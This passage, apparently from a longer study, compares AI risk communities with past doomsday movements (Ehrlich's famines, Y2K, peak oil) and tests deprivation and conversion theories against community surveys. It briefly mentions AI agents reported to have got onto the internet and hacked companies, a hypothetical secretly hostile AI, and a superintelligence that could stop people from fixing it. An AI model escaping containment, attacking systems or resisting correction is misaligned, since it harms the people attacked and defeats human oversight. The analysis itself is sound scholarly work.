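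Public statements are too erratic to show small changes in people's forecasts. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Hinton once giving a 10% chance within twenty years and another time more than 50%. If one person's answers can differ by forty points, a fall of five points would be impossible to detect. People may also state lower probabilities than they believe. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that effective altruists had a record of understating the risk in public, and Coxon said the same of AI executives. Stated probabilities might therefore rise because people have become more candid, even if they are no more afraid.

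Members treat uneventful periods as evidence about timelines. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* lowered the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028 because progress in 2025 had not been unusually fast. In 2026, Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reported a shift in the opposite direction after several models beat expectations. Some members also revise their views of how a disaster might happen. *It's 2030 and we fucked up*, a LessWrong post from July 2026, judged one well-known story of a secretly hostile AI less likely than before because of recent research findings.

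Yudkowsky responded differently to another year without a catastrophe, which by his reasoning was no reassurance because nobody had yet built superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book by giving away a thousand copies "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". They also recounted plenty of alarming news, including AI agents that had got onto the internet and hacked companies.

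That reasoning is valid, and it also means that only what happens after superintelligence arrives can count against the belief. Suppose one person gives a 95% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone within a few years, and another gives 10%. If it arrives and people are still alive after those years, that favours the second estimate over the first by eighteen to one (0.90 ÷ 0.05). No other outcome would test Yudkowsky's prediction as sharply, but it would require someone to build superintelligence, which he wants nobody to do.

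## Secular doomsday communities: population, Y2K and peak oil

Many people have expected catastrophe for technical rather than religious reasons. In the late 1960s, many feared that population growth would soon cause mass famine. In the 1990s, many feared that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, and in the 2000s a smaller number thought that an oil shortage would bring down industrial society. The Breakthrough Institute's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* observes that environmental doom differs from older millennialism because it appears to be based on science. That makes these communities a closer match for the AI risk community than Dorothy Martin's circle is.

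None of the three catastrophes happened when predicted. A forecast of disaster can fail because it was wrong, because it was early, or because people acted on the warning and prevented the disaster. Forecasters have reason to prefer the last two explanations because they are less embarrassing, but sometimes those explanations are true.

### Paul Ehrlich's famines

Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, opened his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* with an unusually clear prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Reason's hostile obituary, *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), quotes the prediction.

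Famines killed people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh and Ethiopia among other places, but nowhere near hundreds of millions, and the world's death rate fell. Farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting new, high-yielding wheat when Ehrlich's book appeared. Even if plant breeders prevented the famine he predicted, his forecast was still wrong, because he had written that "nothing can prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate".

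Ehrlich also proposed policies, some of them brutal. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, writes that Ehrlich wanted the United States to press India into sterilizing men who already had what he considered enough children, and to send helicopters and surgical instruments to help.

In 1968 Ehrlich helped to found Zero Population Growth to promote the milder part of the programme. It asked Americans to stop at two children and campaigned for contraception and legal abortion. It attracted tens of thousands of members within a few years, then lost many of them during the 1970s. American women were by then having fewer than the 2.1 children each that keep a population level in the long run, so members could reasonably have decided that their work in the United States was done. The failed forecast may have had little to do with their leaving. The group still exists as Population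 Connection.

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, offered Ehrlich and two colleagues a bet on the price of any raw materials they liked. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and made an imaginary purchase of $200 worth of each. If the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket rose over ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it fell, they would pay him. By September 1990 the world had about 800 million more people, yet the real price of all five metals had fallen. The basket had lost about 58% of its real value, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

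Simon was partly lucky. Economists who later reran the bet over other ten-year periods since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won more than half of them. Metal prices are also a poor measure of famine. But Ehrlich had chosen the metals and agreed to the terms, so he had little basis for objecting to the test.

Ehrlich never conceded the larger argument. In a 2009 essay, he and his wife Anne, who had worked on the book with him, wrote that perhaps its most serious flaw was being much too optimistic. They also described its stories about the future as scenarios, not predictions. That is fair for the stories, but in the prologue Ehrlich stated flatly what would happen in the 1970s. Bradley (2025), in *Land of the Living Dead*, recalls a 2018 interview in which Ehrlich called the collapse of civilisation a near certainty within decades. According to the Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy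 of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb*, he told American television viewers in December 2022, "Humanity is not sustainable."

So Ehrlich treated his forecast as early. Anyone can do this indefinitely with a forecast that has no final date. Ehrlich had also changed what he was predicting, from famine in a particular decade to the general exhaustion of the planet. Moss (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich's Population Predictions Were Wrong. And Harmful*, points out that China, Japan, South Korea and much of Europe now worry about having too few births. Ehrlich's scientific reputation survived anyway. After he died in March 2026, aged 93, a tribute in the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences called him a "visionary", which provoked Demsas.

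### The year 2000

The Y2K fault was real. Early programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so in 2000 a computer might read "00" as 1900. A pension system that used two-digit years would calculate the age of someone born in 1935 as 64 in 1999 (99 − 35) and −35 in 2000 (0 − 35).

People disagreed about how much would break. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005) describes how a plausible worry about old accounting systems grew to cover lifts, vehicles and vending machines, because these all contained chips. Governments and companies in English-speaking countries checked and rewrote millions of lines of code. Australia reportedly spent A$12 billion, though Quiggin suspects this figure is too high. He puts the worldwide cost at as much as US$500 billion, while The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* puts it at about US$300 billion.

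Despite official assurances, a significant minority stored bottled water and canned food. Some writers expected "The End of The World As We Know It", a phrase common enough to have its own acronym, and a few looked forward to it because they thought a simpler and better society would follow. Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist, combined the computer fault with explicit millenarian belief. The sociologists Andrea Tapia and Lisa McMinn each studied evangelical Christians who fitted Y2K into their existing beliefs about the end times. These preparers belong partly with the religious groups whose prophecies failed, because they used scripture to interpret a date set by a computer fault.

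Quiggin argues that although few policymakers took North and writers like him seriously, these writers unintentionally let advocates of enormous repair programmes see themselves as the sensible centre. People who wanted to repair the most important systems and wait to see what else broke then looked like extremists on the other side.

Within an hour of midnight in New Zealand and Australia on 1 January 2000, it was clear that the Y2K bug had not caused a catastrophe. The most serious fault reported in either country was a bus ticket machine printing the wrong date. Quiggin recalls in *Y2K* that everyone claimed victory. Sceptics said they had been right, and the people who had run the repairs took credit for the lack of serious faults. Some of the few remaining believers in the end of the world suggested that the system had collapsed and that somebody was hiding it.

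### Did the repairs prevent a disaster?

It is hard to show that action prevented a disaster, because we can't see what would have happened without it. Y2K offers an unusually good chance to address this problem by looking at what happened to people who didn't act.

Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and only an estimated 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. A semi-official British body advised travellers to stay away from Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year. Little went wrong in either country. South Korea, Russia, and many small businesses and schools in the countries that spent the most had also done little to prepare, and they too had few problems.

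Defenders of the repairs answered that these countries used fewer computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, and adds that a country with old machines should have suffered more, since the fault was in old code. Another answer, in an article from The Conversation reprinted by Down To Earth, is that the critics overlook software patches for the bug. If a company in California fixed its program, a customer in Milan could benefit without doing any repair work. Quiggin replies that the official account required checking vast numbers of individual devices, which no foreign patch could do. If other people's patches were enough, Australia could have waited for them too.

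Events in 1999 also suggested that the alarm was too great. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of Y2K failures would occur that year, partly because many organisations' accounting systems would reach the 2000 financial year early. On that estimate, there should have been at most 1.9 failures outside 1999 for each one during it (65 ÷ 35). Since nobody reported a failure of a critical system in 1999, Quiggin concluded that the best estimate for 2000 was also zero. Zero is a little too exact, but thousands of sudden failures had become very unlikely.

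Quiggin had argued in print in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble, so he was partly judging his own prediction. His evidence still shows that much of the money was wasted, but not that the bug was a hoax. Italy did work on its critical systems, so we can't tell from its experience what would have happened if nobody had repaired a bank or a power station. In surveys before 1 January 2000, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K glitches, most of which they had fixed without the public noticing. Most likely, the bug could never have ended the world, but repairs prevented some real trouble, and people could have fixed most of the rest as it appeared.

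This comparison would be much harder to make for an AI catastrophe. A country that ignored Y2K put mainly its own computers at risk. If a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, careful and careless countries would share the same outcome, so none could serve as the comparison that Italy did for Y2K. Researchers could still compare smaller harms, such as how often models with and without a particular safeguard help someone commit a crime.

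### The peak oil movement

*Peak oil* is the moment when world oil production reaches its maximum. Production can't grow forever, because the earth contains a limited amount of oil. Believers also claimed that the peak was close and that the shortage after it would wreck industrial society. Common Dreams (2015) dates the modern movement to a March 1998 article in *Scientific American* by the petroleum geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère.

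Schneider-Mayerson (2013), in *National Decline as the End of the World*, estimated that more than 200,000 Americans adopted this belief between 2005 and 2010. He surveyed about 1,000 of them, then about 600, and did three years of fieldwork. Most were white, male and politically liberal. The estimate is rough, as a profile of him, Yale-NUS's *Peak Oil*, gives a figure of over 100,000.

Many peak oil believers changed how they lived. Resilience's *Peak Oil* (2017), a sympathiser's review of Schneider-Mayerson's book, reports that nearly 75% of survey respondents had stockpiled goods, 53% drove less and one in five had changed occupation. Only 11% had done nothing. The respondents were readers of two popular peak oil blogs that had linked to the survey, so the figures probably exaggerate what a typical believer did.

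More surprisingly, over half of the respondents had never met another believer in person, according to Bello (2021), in *Matthew Schneider-Mayerson, Peak Oil. Apocalyptic Environmentalism and Libertarian Political Culture*. Twenty-six had left their partners because of their convictions, and half of those had never met a fellow believer. This matters for the claim that AI risk communities resemble millenarian movements only where members share homes, jobs and friends, because people can evidently make large personal sacrifices for a frightening belief they got from a website.

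The movement had a political side. Resilience's *Peaksters on the Potomac* (2006) describes a conference, sponsored by the University of Maryland, that gave the movement some credibility in Washington. Two members of Congress had founded a peak oil caucus the year before. But most believers expected national governments to cope badly with scarce oil, and they preferred to buy land or store food. Some also hoped that the collapse would lead to a better world. Schneider-Mayerson's *Disaster Movies and the Peak Oil Movement* identifies both this hope and fatalism in the believers' ideology.

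Then American companies learned to extract large amounts of oil from shale. John Michael Greer, who had blogged about peak oil since 2006, explains the movement's mistake in *Why the Peak Oil Movement Failed* (Resilience, 2016). Most of the movement had assumed that geology would set the pace, so prices would climb steeply once production peaked. Instead, high prices made people use less oil and made the oil in shale and tar sands worth extracting, and prices fell again.

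By Greer's account, the peak oil organisations collapsed. The Oil Drum, one of the two most influential websites, closed. The other, Energy Bulletin, became Resilience, the general environmental site that later republished his essay. The American branch of the Association for the Study of Peak Oil and Gas opened a lobbying office in Washington before securing long-term funding, because it expected events to force politicians to listen. By 2016 the branch was apparently moribund.

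Belief in peak oil lasted better than the organisations. When Schneider-Mayerson surveyed believers again after the shale boom, only 10% now questioned it, and the others' fear of catastrophe had mostly shifted to climate change. People who had lost interest were probably less likely to answer, so the true share of doubters may be higher. Even so, the pattern is nearly the reverse of the one in Leland Jensen's sect in Montana, where members kept coming to meetings but stopped caring much about the predicted dates.

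Production of a finite fuel will peak someday, so the prediction that oil production would peak could only be early, not wrong. The claim that a peak around 2005 or 2010 would quickly lead to collapse was wrong, because it rested on a false assumption about prices. Believers who defend the geology when asked about the collapse are defending a claim that gave no one a reason to stockpile food.

### What the AI risk community shares with each

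| Feature | Population | Y2K | Peak oil | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert core | A prominent biologist, though many economists disagreed | Programmers, who agreed on the fault but not on its scale | Petroleum geologists | Leading AI researchers, though others disagree |
| Policy programme | Contraception and small families, and for some people coercion | Repair before a fixed deadline | Weak, since most believers expected governments to fail | Safety research, testing and laws, and for some people a halt |
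| Lifestyle change | Fewer children | A few weeks' food and water | Stockpiles, land and new occupations | Mainly new careers |
| Date | The 1970s | Midnight on 31 December 1999 | Usually soon, seldom exact | Varies, and often only a probability |

The AI risk community's experts are closer to their subject than Ehrlich was to his. Ehrlich was an expert on butterflies writing about agriculture, whereas Hinton and Bengio helped invent the technology they warn about. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that prominent researchers backed Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. But the petroleum geologists knew a lot about rock, and their forecasts still failed because they had not allowed enough for prices. Knowing how to train a model may likewise be little help in predicting how governments and companies will react to it.

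As a policy issue, AI risk looks most like Y2K, because many of its experts want institutions to spend money before anything goes badly wrong. But AI researchers haven't agreed on what a fix would look like, as Y2K programmers had. Forlini (2026) made this complaint in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, writing that Coxon had not said what anyone was supposed to do.

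The incentives around Y2K and AI also differ. Quiggin points out that a manager who ordered too many Y2K repairs risked nothing, since a quiet new year would look like success, while one who ordered too few could end up in court. Companies therefore had reason to overspend. An AI company that delays a model for safety may lose customers to a rival, so its incentives could lead it to do too little.

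Like the peakists, the AI risk community lives largely online, and some of its members are ready to change careers because of a forecast. Peakists who took up farming wanted to survive the collapse, while AI risk workers who take jobs in safety research usually want to prevent a catastrophe. Stockpiling makes little sense against extinction. Steinberg's *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?* mentions a neighbour in a Chicago suburb who was storing freeze-dried food because of AI, but this is a single anecdote. Nobody seems to have asked AI risk believers the questions that Schneider-Mayerson asked peakists about stockpiles, jobs and marriages. Such a survey would be inexpensive and useful.

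### Ehrlich as an argument against AI warnings

Critics have compared Yudkowsky to Ehrlich since at least 2023, when Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023) quoted Ehrlich's line "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" and invited readers to mistake it for one of Yudkowsky's. The comparison became common after Coxon's warning. Issues & Insights' *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) set Coxon's words above Ehrlich's 1970 forecast that 100 to 200 million people a year would starve. Strom's *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID* (2026) preferred Y2K as a precedent. In November, Recht's *The Doom Franchise* (2026) compared AI forecasts to Ehrlich's book and to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 study that used a computer model to warn of environmental collapse.

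Recht's version is the best of these because it is about method. Ehrlich and the modellers of the 1970s extended a rising curve until it reached disaster, and some AI forecasters also extend rising curves. In all three older cases, the forecasters underestimated how people would respond. Farmers planted better wheat, drillers extracted oil from shale, and programmers fixed the faulty code. Anyone who predicts an AI catastrophe should be able to explain why people won't respond to this danger in time, when they did in the earlier cases.

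The editorial is much weaker. It quotes Coxon as predicting that "AI can kill us all by the end of the decade", but a few lines later it shows that he wrote that the people building AI believe it *could*. Ehrlich said that hundreds of millions *would* die whatever anyone did. Estimates of AI risk, by contrast, vary widely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists figures from 99.99% down to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's view that AI doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and quotes Hinton calling all such numbers wild guesses. If 2030 passed without a catastrophe, that would refute a prediction like Ehrlich's, but not what Coxon wrote.

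The political scientist Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, sees this hedging as a trick. He lists a century of failed warnings about war and nuclear weapons, and predicts that if we are still here in ten years, people who gave a 10% chance of extinction will announce that they were 90% right. They could fairly say that they had expected to survive, but they shouldn't get much credit for it, since nearly everyone else expected the same.

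A list of failed warnings is evidence against the next one, but weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, to invent a figure, that people have issued 20 serious warnings of worldwide catastrophe and all 20 have failed. A crude old formula, the *rule of succession*, estimates the chance that the next one will come true by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, which gives 1 ÷ 22, or about 4.5%. That is far below Yudkowsky's estimate but above the 3% that the median AI expert gave in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Even someone who knew nothing about AI except this record would have no reason to treat the risk as zero.

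We learn more from Ehrlich's failed prediction than from a failed warning of extinction, because a famine on the scale he described would have left plenty of witnesses. People who want to discredit warnings also tend to leave out the ones that were right. The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) contrasts the examples of wrongly ignored dangers in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, such as leaded petrol, with failed alarms from Malthus to Y2K. It concludes that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

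Andrew Doyle, a British writer, thought in September that it was too easy to dismiss the AI warnings as a repeat of earlier doomsday warnings, because many came from researchers with formidable credentials. Ehrlich had formidable credentials too, so they can't settle much. It is more useful to ask whether people could recover from the first serious failure. Quiggin's advice for most computers in 1999 was to wait until something broke and then fix it, and this would probably work for most faults in AI systems. It would not work for a superintelligence that could stop people from fixing it, which is the case AI risk workers fear most. We can't learn from wheat harvests or oil prices whether anyone will build one.

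## Are believers in AI catastrophe or salvation deprived or under strain?

Sociologists long explained millenarian movements by hardship, reasoning that people who are doing badly have the most to gain from the overthrow of the present world. This explanation fits medieval beggars much better than software engineers. But later versions also count disappointment and anxiety as hardship, and these are difficult to rule out for anyone.

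### Theories of deprivation and disaster

In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), Norman Cohn traced many medieval millenarian outbreaks to what he called the rootless poor: landless peasants, beggars and casual workers in places such as Flanders and the Rhine valley, where trade and population were growing fast. Many settled villagers were just as poor, but they had protection that the rootless poor lacked, from relatives, customs and a lord with some duties toward them. When plague or famine came, some of the rootless poor followed a prophet who promised them a part in the last battle of history.

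The Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Deprivation Theory* distinguishes absolute deprivation, such as poverty, from relative deprivation, the gap between what people expect from life and what they get. In 1962 the anthropologist David Aberle applied relative deprivation to millenarian movements. He argued that people can feel deprived of status or worth as well as possessions, and that they may compare their lives with their own past, the future they had expected, or other people's lives. EBSCO's *Relative deprivation theory* adds that groups often compare themselves with particular peers instead of the world at large. So an engineer on a good salary can feel poor beside college friends who founded companies.

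The sociologist Charles Glock listed five kinds of deprivation in the 1960s:

- *Economic*: too little money.
- *Social*: too little prestige or power.
- *Organismic*: poor physical or mental health.
- *Ethical*: a conflict between a person's values and those of society.
- *Psychic*: no satisfying set of values to live by.

Glock expected ethical deprivation to produce reform movements and psychic deprivation to produce what he called cults. Someone who thinks society is recklessly ignoring a danger from AI could count as ethically deprived, but so could anyone who wants social reform of any kind.

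In *Disaster and the Millennium* (1974), the political scientist Michael Barkun argued that people become ready to believe in the end of the world after disaster has destroyed the world they know. He thought that one disaster was seldom enough, and that a movement also needed apocalyptic ideas to draw on, a charismatic leader, and a fairly small and uniform community. He later applied the theory to the Millerites of upstate New York, who had been through an economic depression before they began to expect the end.

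These theories have some good evidence behind them. *Millenarism* lists many movements that arose when colonial powers disrupted other societies, including the Ghost Dance in North America and the "cargo" cults of the South Pacific. Talmon also observed that similar conditions often produce similar movements with no contact between them, which would be unlikely if conditions didn't matter.

### Why hardship explains so little

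Hardship is common, but millenarian movements are rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of a country's people feel deprived and one person in 10,000 joins a movement. Even if every member came from the deprived group, only one deprived person in 3,000 would have joined (0.30 ÷ 0.0001 = 3,000), and deprivation alone would not explain why the other 2,999 had not.

Deprivation also doesn't easily explain when movements arise. Talmon describes millenarian outbreaks in nineteenth-century Andalusia that came roughly every ten years for more than seventy years. Poverty that lasted the whole time can't by itself explain why people rose up in some years and not others.

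Researchers have usually inferred the deprivation after the fact, by starting with a movement and finding something its members lacked. Relative deprivation is especially easy to find this way. EBSCO's *Social Movement Theory* describes it as arising when society blocks desires that have become legitimate expectations, but unreasonable hopes can be just as frustrating, and if they count too, nearly everyone is deprived of something.

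A control group helps with this problem. In a study published in 1977, the sociologist Max Heirich compared Catholics who had joined the Pentecostal movement within their church with similar Catholics who had not. Many converts reported stress before their conversion, but stress was also common among the others and explained little about who converted. A study of converts alone would have seemed to confirm the theory. Contact with existing members explained conversion better, mainly among people who were already on a religious search. Heirich relied on people's memories of stress, and most Catholic Pentecostals weren't waiting for the end of the world. Still, anyone who claims that unhappiness drives people to believe in AI doom should have to show that believers were unhappier than similar people who don't believe in it.

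### What the community surveys show

Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, runs the largest regular survey of people in or near the rationalist community. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports 5,975 respondents. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares the blog's readers with American adults in the General Social Survey, a long-running national study. Its author warns that AI wrote much of the code for the analysis, so small differences deserve little weight.

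| | Astral Codex Ten, 2025 | LessWrong, 2024 | Effective altruists, 2024 | US adults, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 5,975 | 279 | 2,078 | National sample |
| Average age | 38 | 32 | 32 | 50 |
| Male | 88% | 92% | 69% | 45% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 88% | 70% | No comparable figure | 36% |
| Students | 11% | 19% | 23% | 3% |
| Unemployed | 5% | 11% | No comparable figure | 5% |
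| Not religious | 77% | 89% | Not asked that year | 27% |

People in these communities differ from Cohn's rootless poor. Half of the Astral Codex Ten respondents have a graduate or professional degree, compared with 14% of American adults. Among effective altruists who named a university, about 30% had attended one of the world's top 25. The effective altruist survey dropped its income question after 2020, but that year's survey found relatively few respondents who had money troubles in childhood.

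LessWrong users who reported their income earned less than their degrees would suggest. The median was $65,000 a year, and a quarter earned $20,000 or less. Students probably account for much of the low end. Only 153 people gave an income, so the figures are weak evidence about everyone else.

LessWrong's unemployment figure is the best evidence in these surveys for economic strain. Leaving out students and retired people makes the comparison fairer. Of the LessWrong respondents who were either working or unemployed, about 14% were unemployed (29 of 210), compared with roughly 8% of Americans and 7% of Astral Codex Ten readers. Some of the 29 may have been between research grants, and unemployed people may be overrepresented because they have more time for questionnaires. A larger sample could test whether the gap appears again.

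All three surveys depend on volunteers. LessWrong's had 3,083 respondents in 2016 and 279 in 2024, and nobody knows how the readers who didn't answer differ from those who did. But self-selection would have to be extreme to hide a large number of poor and uneducated believers. If Astral Codex Ten readers had graduate degrees at the American rate of 14%, readers with those degrees would have to be about six times as likely as other readers to fill in the survey.

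A more serious problem is that many respondents don't believe in AI catastrophe. Among Astral Codex Ten readers surveyed, 43% said they were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI, 22% were neutral, and 35% had little or no worry. The surveys therefore describe a readership from which believers might come, rather than believers specifically.

That mixture also makes something like Heirich's test possible. About 5,500 respondents let Alexander publish their answers, which anyone can download. A researcher could compare worried and unworried readers of the same age and education to see whether the worried ones earn less or are more often out of work. No one seems to have published such a comparison. Even if the worried readers did earn less, their worry might be the cause, since some people leave well-paid jobs to work on AI safety.

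### Mental health

Several surveys have asked effective altruists about their mental health. *EA Mental Health Survey Results and Analysis* reports the results of an early one, which Danica Willbanks ran with 303 respondents, and warns against taking the estimates at face value. *2021 EA Mental Health Survey Results* covers 352 responses, in which depression and anxiety were the most common problems. Its organizers wanted to learn about the experiences of struggling members, not to measure how many there were. People with mental health problems are also more likely to answer a survey on the subject, so neither survey shows whether effective altruists are unusually unwell.

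The 2022 general survey of effective altruists is better for this purpose because people didn't sign up for it to discuss their mental health. *Positive effects of EA on mental health* (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2025) reports that most respondents thought their involvement had been neutral or good for them. Longtermists, who are more likely to worry about AI, did not answer significantly differently from people focused on present-day problems. If fear of extinction were seriously harming people, we might expect longtermists to report worse effects.

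But the survey missed people who had left because of bad experiences, and respondents reported how involvement had changed their mental health, not how healthy they had been when they joined. Wise and colleagues also know of no study comparing effective altruists with similar people outside the movement. Without one, the claim that distressed people are drawn to effective altruism remains untested. Wise and colleagues add that the effects of involvement may have changed since 2022 as concern about existential risk grew.

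### Lost faith, low status and anxiety

Torres's "religion-shaped hole", the idea that people lose their faith and find a replacement in AI, is a version of Glock's psychic deprivation. Many LessWrong readers could have gone through this. In the 2024 survey, 89% were atheist or agnostic, though 63% had grown up in theist families. But about half of those families were only lukewarm about religion, so leaving it may not have been much of a loss. Many people have also given up religion without becoming interested in superintelligence.

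The theory predicts that readers who lost a faith will be more worried about AI, or more hopeful about the singularity, than readers who grew up without one. It would gain further support if former believers said they had missed religion before they heard about AI. If people from atheist families hold the same beliefs at the same rate, lost faith can't be the main cause. The Astral Codex Ten data include religious background, so researchers could test the first prediction now.

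Survey answers that suggest a longing for meaning are hard to interpret without a comparison group. In LessWrong's 2023 survey, for example, 74% of the people who answered a joke question said their lives should contain more mysterious old wizards dropping hints about perilous quests. Fantasy readers with no opinion about AI might well give the same answer.

Believers may also feel that their status is lower than their abilities deserve. The 66 LessWrong respondents who gave an IQ in 2024 reported an average of 137, and people who think they are that clever may expect a great deal from life. A movement that says a few careful thinkers could save the world would then offer them the importance their jobs don't. Researchers would have to find that people became worried about AI after a career disappointment, or that worry is more common among people in jobs below their qualifications, to support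 this explanation. It would be weakened if successful people were just as worried.

Hinton and Bengio fit the status theory poorly, since few scientists have more prestige. The theory could be stretched to cover them, because even a Turing Award winner may feel ignored. But it would then find status deprivation in both an unemployed graduate and the most honoured people in the field, and would no longer predict anything.

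Anxiety about the future is the most plausible kind of strain, but also the hardest to separate from the belief. Someone who thinks AI may kill her children will naturally be anxious. Anxiety can explain the belief only if it comes first. To test this, researchers would need to measure anxiety in people who haven't yet heard the arguments, then see whether the more anxious ones are more likely to accept them. Existing surveys can't be used for this because they don't record how anxious people were before they heard about AI risk.

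General anxiety about AI is also far too common to explain who joins a small community. In the 2024 General Social Survey, 68% of the roughly 1,500 Americans who answered the question were somewhat or extremely worried that AI would take over many human jobs, but hardly any of them have joined an AI risk group.

Barkun's theory fits no better, because it requires a disaster that has already happened, and the one AI risk workers fear hasn't. The Extropians were also hopeful, and they attracted members during the prosperous 1990s. LessWrong opened in 2009, during a financial crisis, which could be taken as weak support for the theory.

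### Nearness to the technology

A simpler explanation is that people who work with computers hear about new computer technology first. In LessWrong's 2024 survey, 58% worked or studied in computing, including 15% in AI. Computing employs a lot of young, educated men, so this could explain much of the community's makeup without hardship. If this explanation is right, concern should spread to other kinds of people as AI becomes part of their lives, rather than mainly to people who are struggling, as a deprivation theory predicts.

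Nearness to the technology explains who hears the argument better than it explains who accepts it. Most programmers have never joined an AI risk group, and many AI researchers know the argument and reject it. Exposure to the ideas may also matter more than working with the technology. More of the 2024 respondents had found LessWrong through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction than by any other route. Field also found that the AI experts least familiar with AI safety were the least worried, which would fit this explanation.

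To tell whether nearness to AI or strain better explains belief, researchers would need to study people who are equally close to AI and have all heard the case for danger. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports demographic and personality data from about 125 alignment researchers. A control group could come from engineers at the same companies who understand the argument and don't believe it. If the two groups had similar careers, religious histories and mental health before they formed their views, strain would explain very little of why one group believes and the other doesn't.

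## How people join and leave AI risk communities

Many people are under strain, but very few of them join a group that expects the end of the world. In *Becoming a World-Saver*, Lofland and Stark (1965) tried to identify what else has to happen before someone joins. They studied a small group on the American West Coast that expected God to restore the world to the condition of the Garden of Eden by 1967. The group, whose name they disguised, was the first American branch of Sun Myung Moon's Unification Church. It had 21 converts by mid-1963.

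According to their model, someone becomes a fully committed member only if all seven of these conditions hold:

1. *Tension*: the person has long felt a painful gap between the life they have and the one they want.
2. *A religious outlook*: they look for religious solutions to their problems, not psychiatric or political ones.
3. *Seeking*: ordinary churches have disappointed them, and they are looking for something else.
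4. *A turning point*: they meet the group just after moving, losing a job, leaving school or the like.
5. *A bond with a member*: they become fond of someone in the group, or already were.
6. *Weak ties outside*: nobody else is close enough to talk them out of it.
7. *Intensive contact*: they see committed members every day, usually by living with them.

The first six conditions produce a *verbal convert*, who sincerely professes the belief but does little about it. The seventh produces a *total convert*. The group's missionary, called Miss Lee by Lofland and Stark, won over a housewife, then two of her neighbours, one neighbour's husband and his workmate. All five remained verbal converts for months and gave the group their time and money only after Miss Lee moved into one of their houses. Lofland and Stark wrote that final conversion meant "coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

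Lofland and Stark's conversion model fitted all 15 converts for whom they had full information, but they had built it from those same people. Lofland at first suggested that the model applied universally. Breschel reports in an encyclopedia entry that Lofland later said he had meant it only as an example of how to model conversion to one movement.

### What survived a test

In *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, Snow and Phillips (1980) tested the model on the American branch of Nichiren Shoshu, a Japanese Buddhist movement whose members chant to a sacred scroll. Snow had spent a year and a half in the movement as a nominal convert. They also sampled 504 testimonies from the movement's newspaper, of which 330 had enough detail to test most of the model's conditions.

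Members described unhappy pasts, with about three problems each, but Americans in general also reported many problems in national surveys. Some members said they hadn't noticed any problems until they joined. One now considered his old self a total loser, but said that at the time "I thought I was pretty cool". Snow and Phillips concluded that conversion can lead people to reinterpret their past as miserable, so a convert's account of past misery doesn't show what caused the conversion. Only 22% had been religious seekers or had looked to religion to solve their problems.

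Turning points were hard to identify for the same reason. In 72% of the testimonies, the member mentioned an event such as a divorce or a lost job. But the events that members themselves called turning points usually happened after they joined. One woman's turning point came when the movement's leader waved at her at a convention.

The evidence supported two conditions, friendship with members and intensive contact. Friends had recruited 58% of the sample and relatives another 24%. Ties to outsiders didn't have to weaken, and some grew stronger, because members lived at home and treated everyone they knew as a possible recruit. Snow and Phillips suspected that people need to break with outsiders mainly when a group lives communally or has a bad reputation.

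The 82% figure leaves out people who had a friend in the movement and never joined, so it shows how recruits arrived but not how often friendship succeeds in recruiting anyone. Later research mostly agrees that recruits come through friends. Everton, in *Networks and Religion*, reviews studies of Mormons, New Age groups and Venezuelan evangelicals, and summarizes the original finding as people joining when their ties to members exceeded their ties to outsiders. The Hare Krishnas were an exception because they required recruits to cut outside ties, which left them with no outside friends to recruit.

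### How AI risk workers say they got involved

Effective altruists are less likely to have been introduced to the movement by a friend. In their 2024 survey, 18% said they first heard of effective altruism from a personal contact. Another 16% named 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and promotes work on AI risk, and 13% named a book, article or blog post. Local and university groups accounted for about 8%. These categories overlap, because a friend may recommend a website, and hearing about a movement isn't the same as joining it.

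Friends seem to matter more after people have first heard of effective altruism. Among highly engaged respondents, 61% said personal contact had been important in getting them involved, compared with 27% of the less engaged. The two groups differed much less in how many had first heard of effective altruism from someone they knew (20% and 16%). This looks like the difference between verbal and total converts. But being more involved could also lead to more personal contact, since people who go to many conferences meet many effective altruists.

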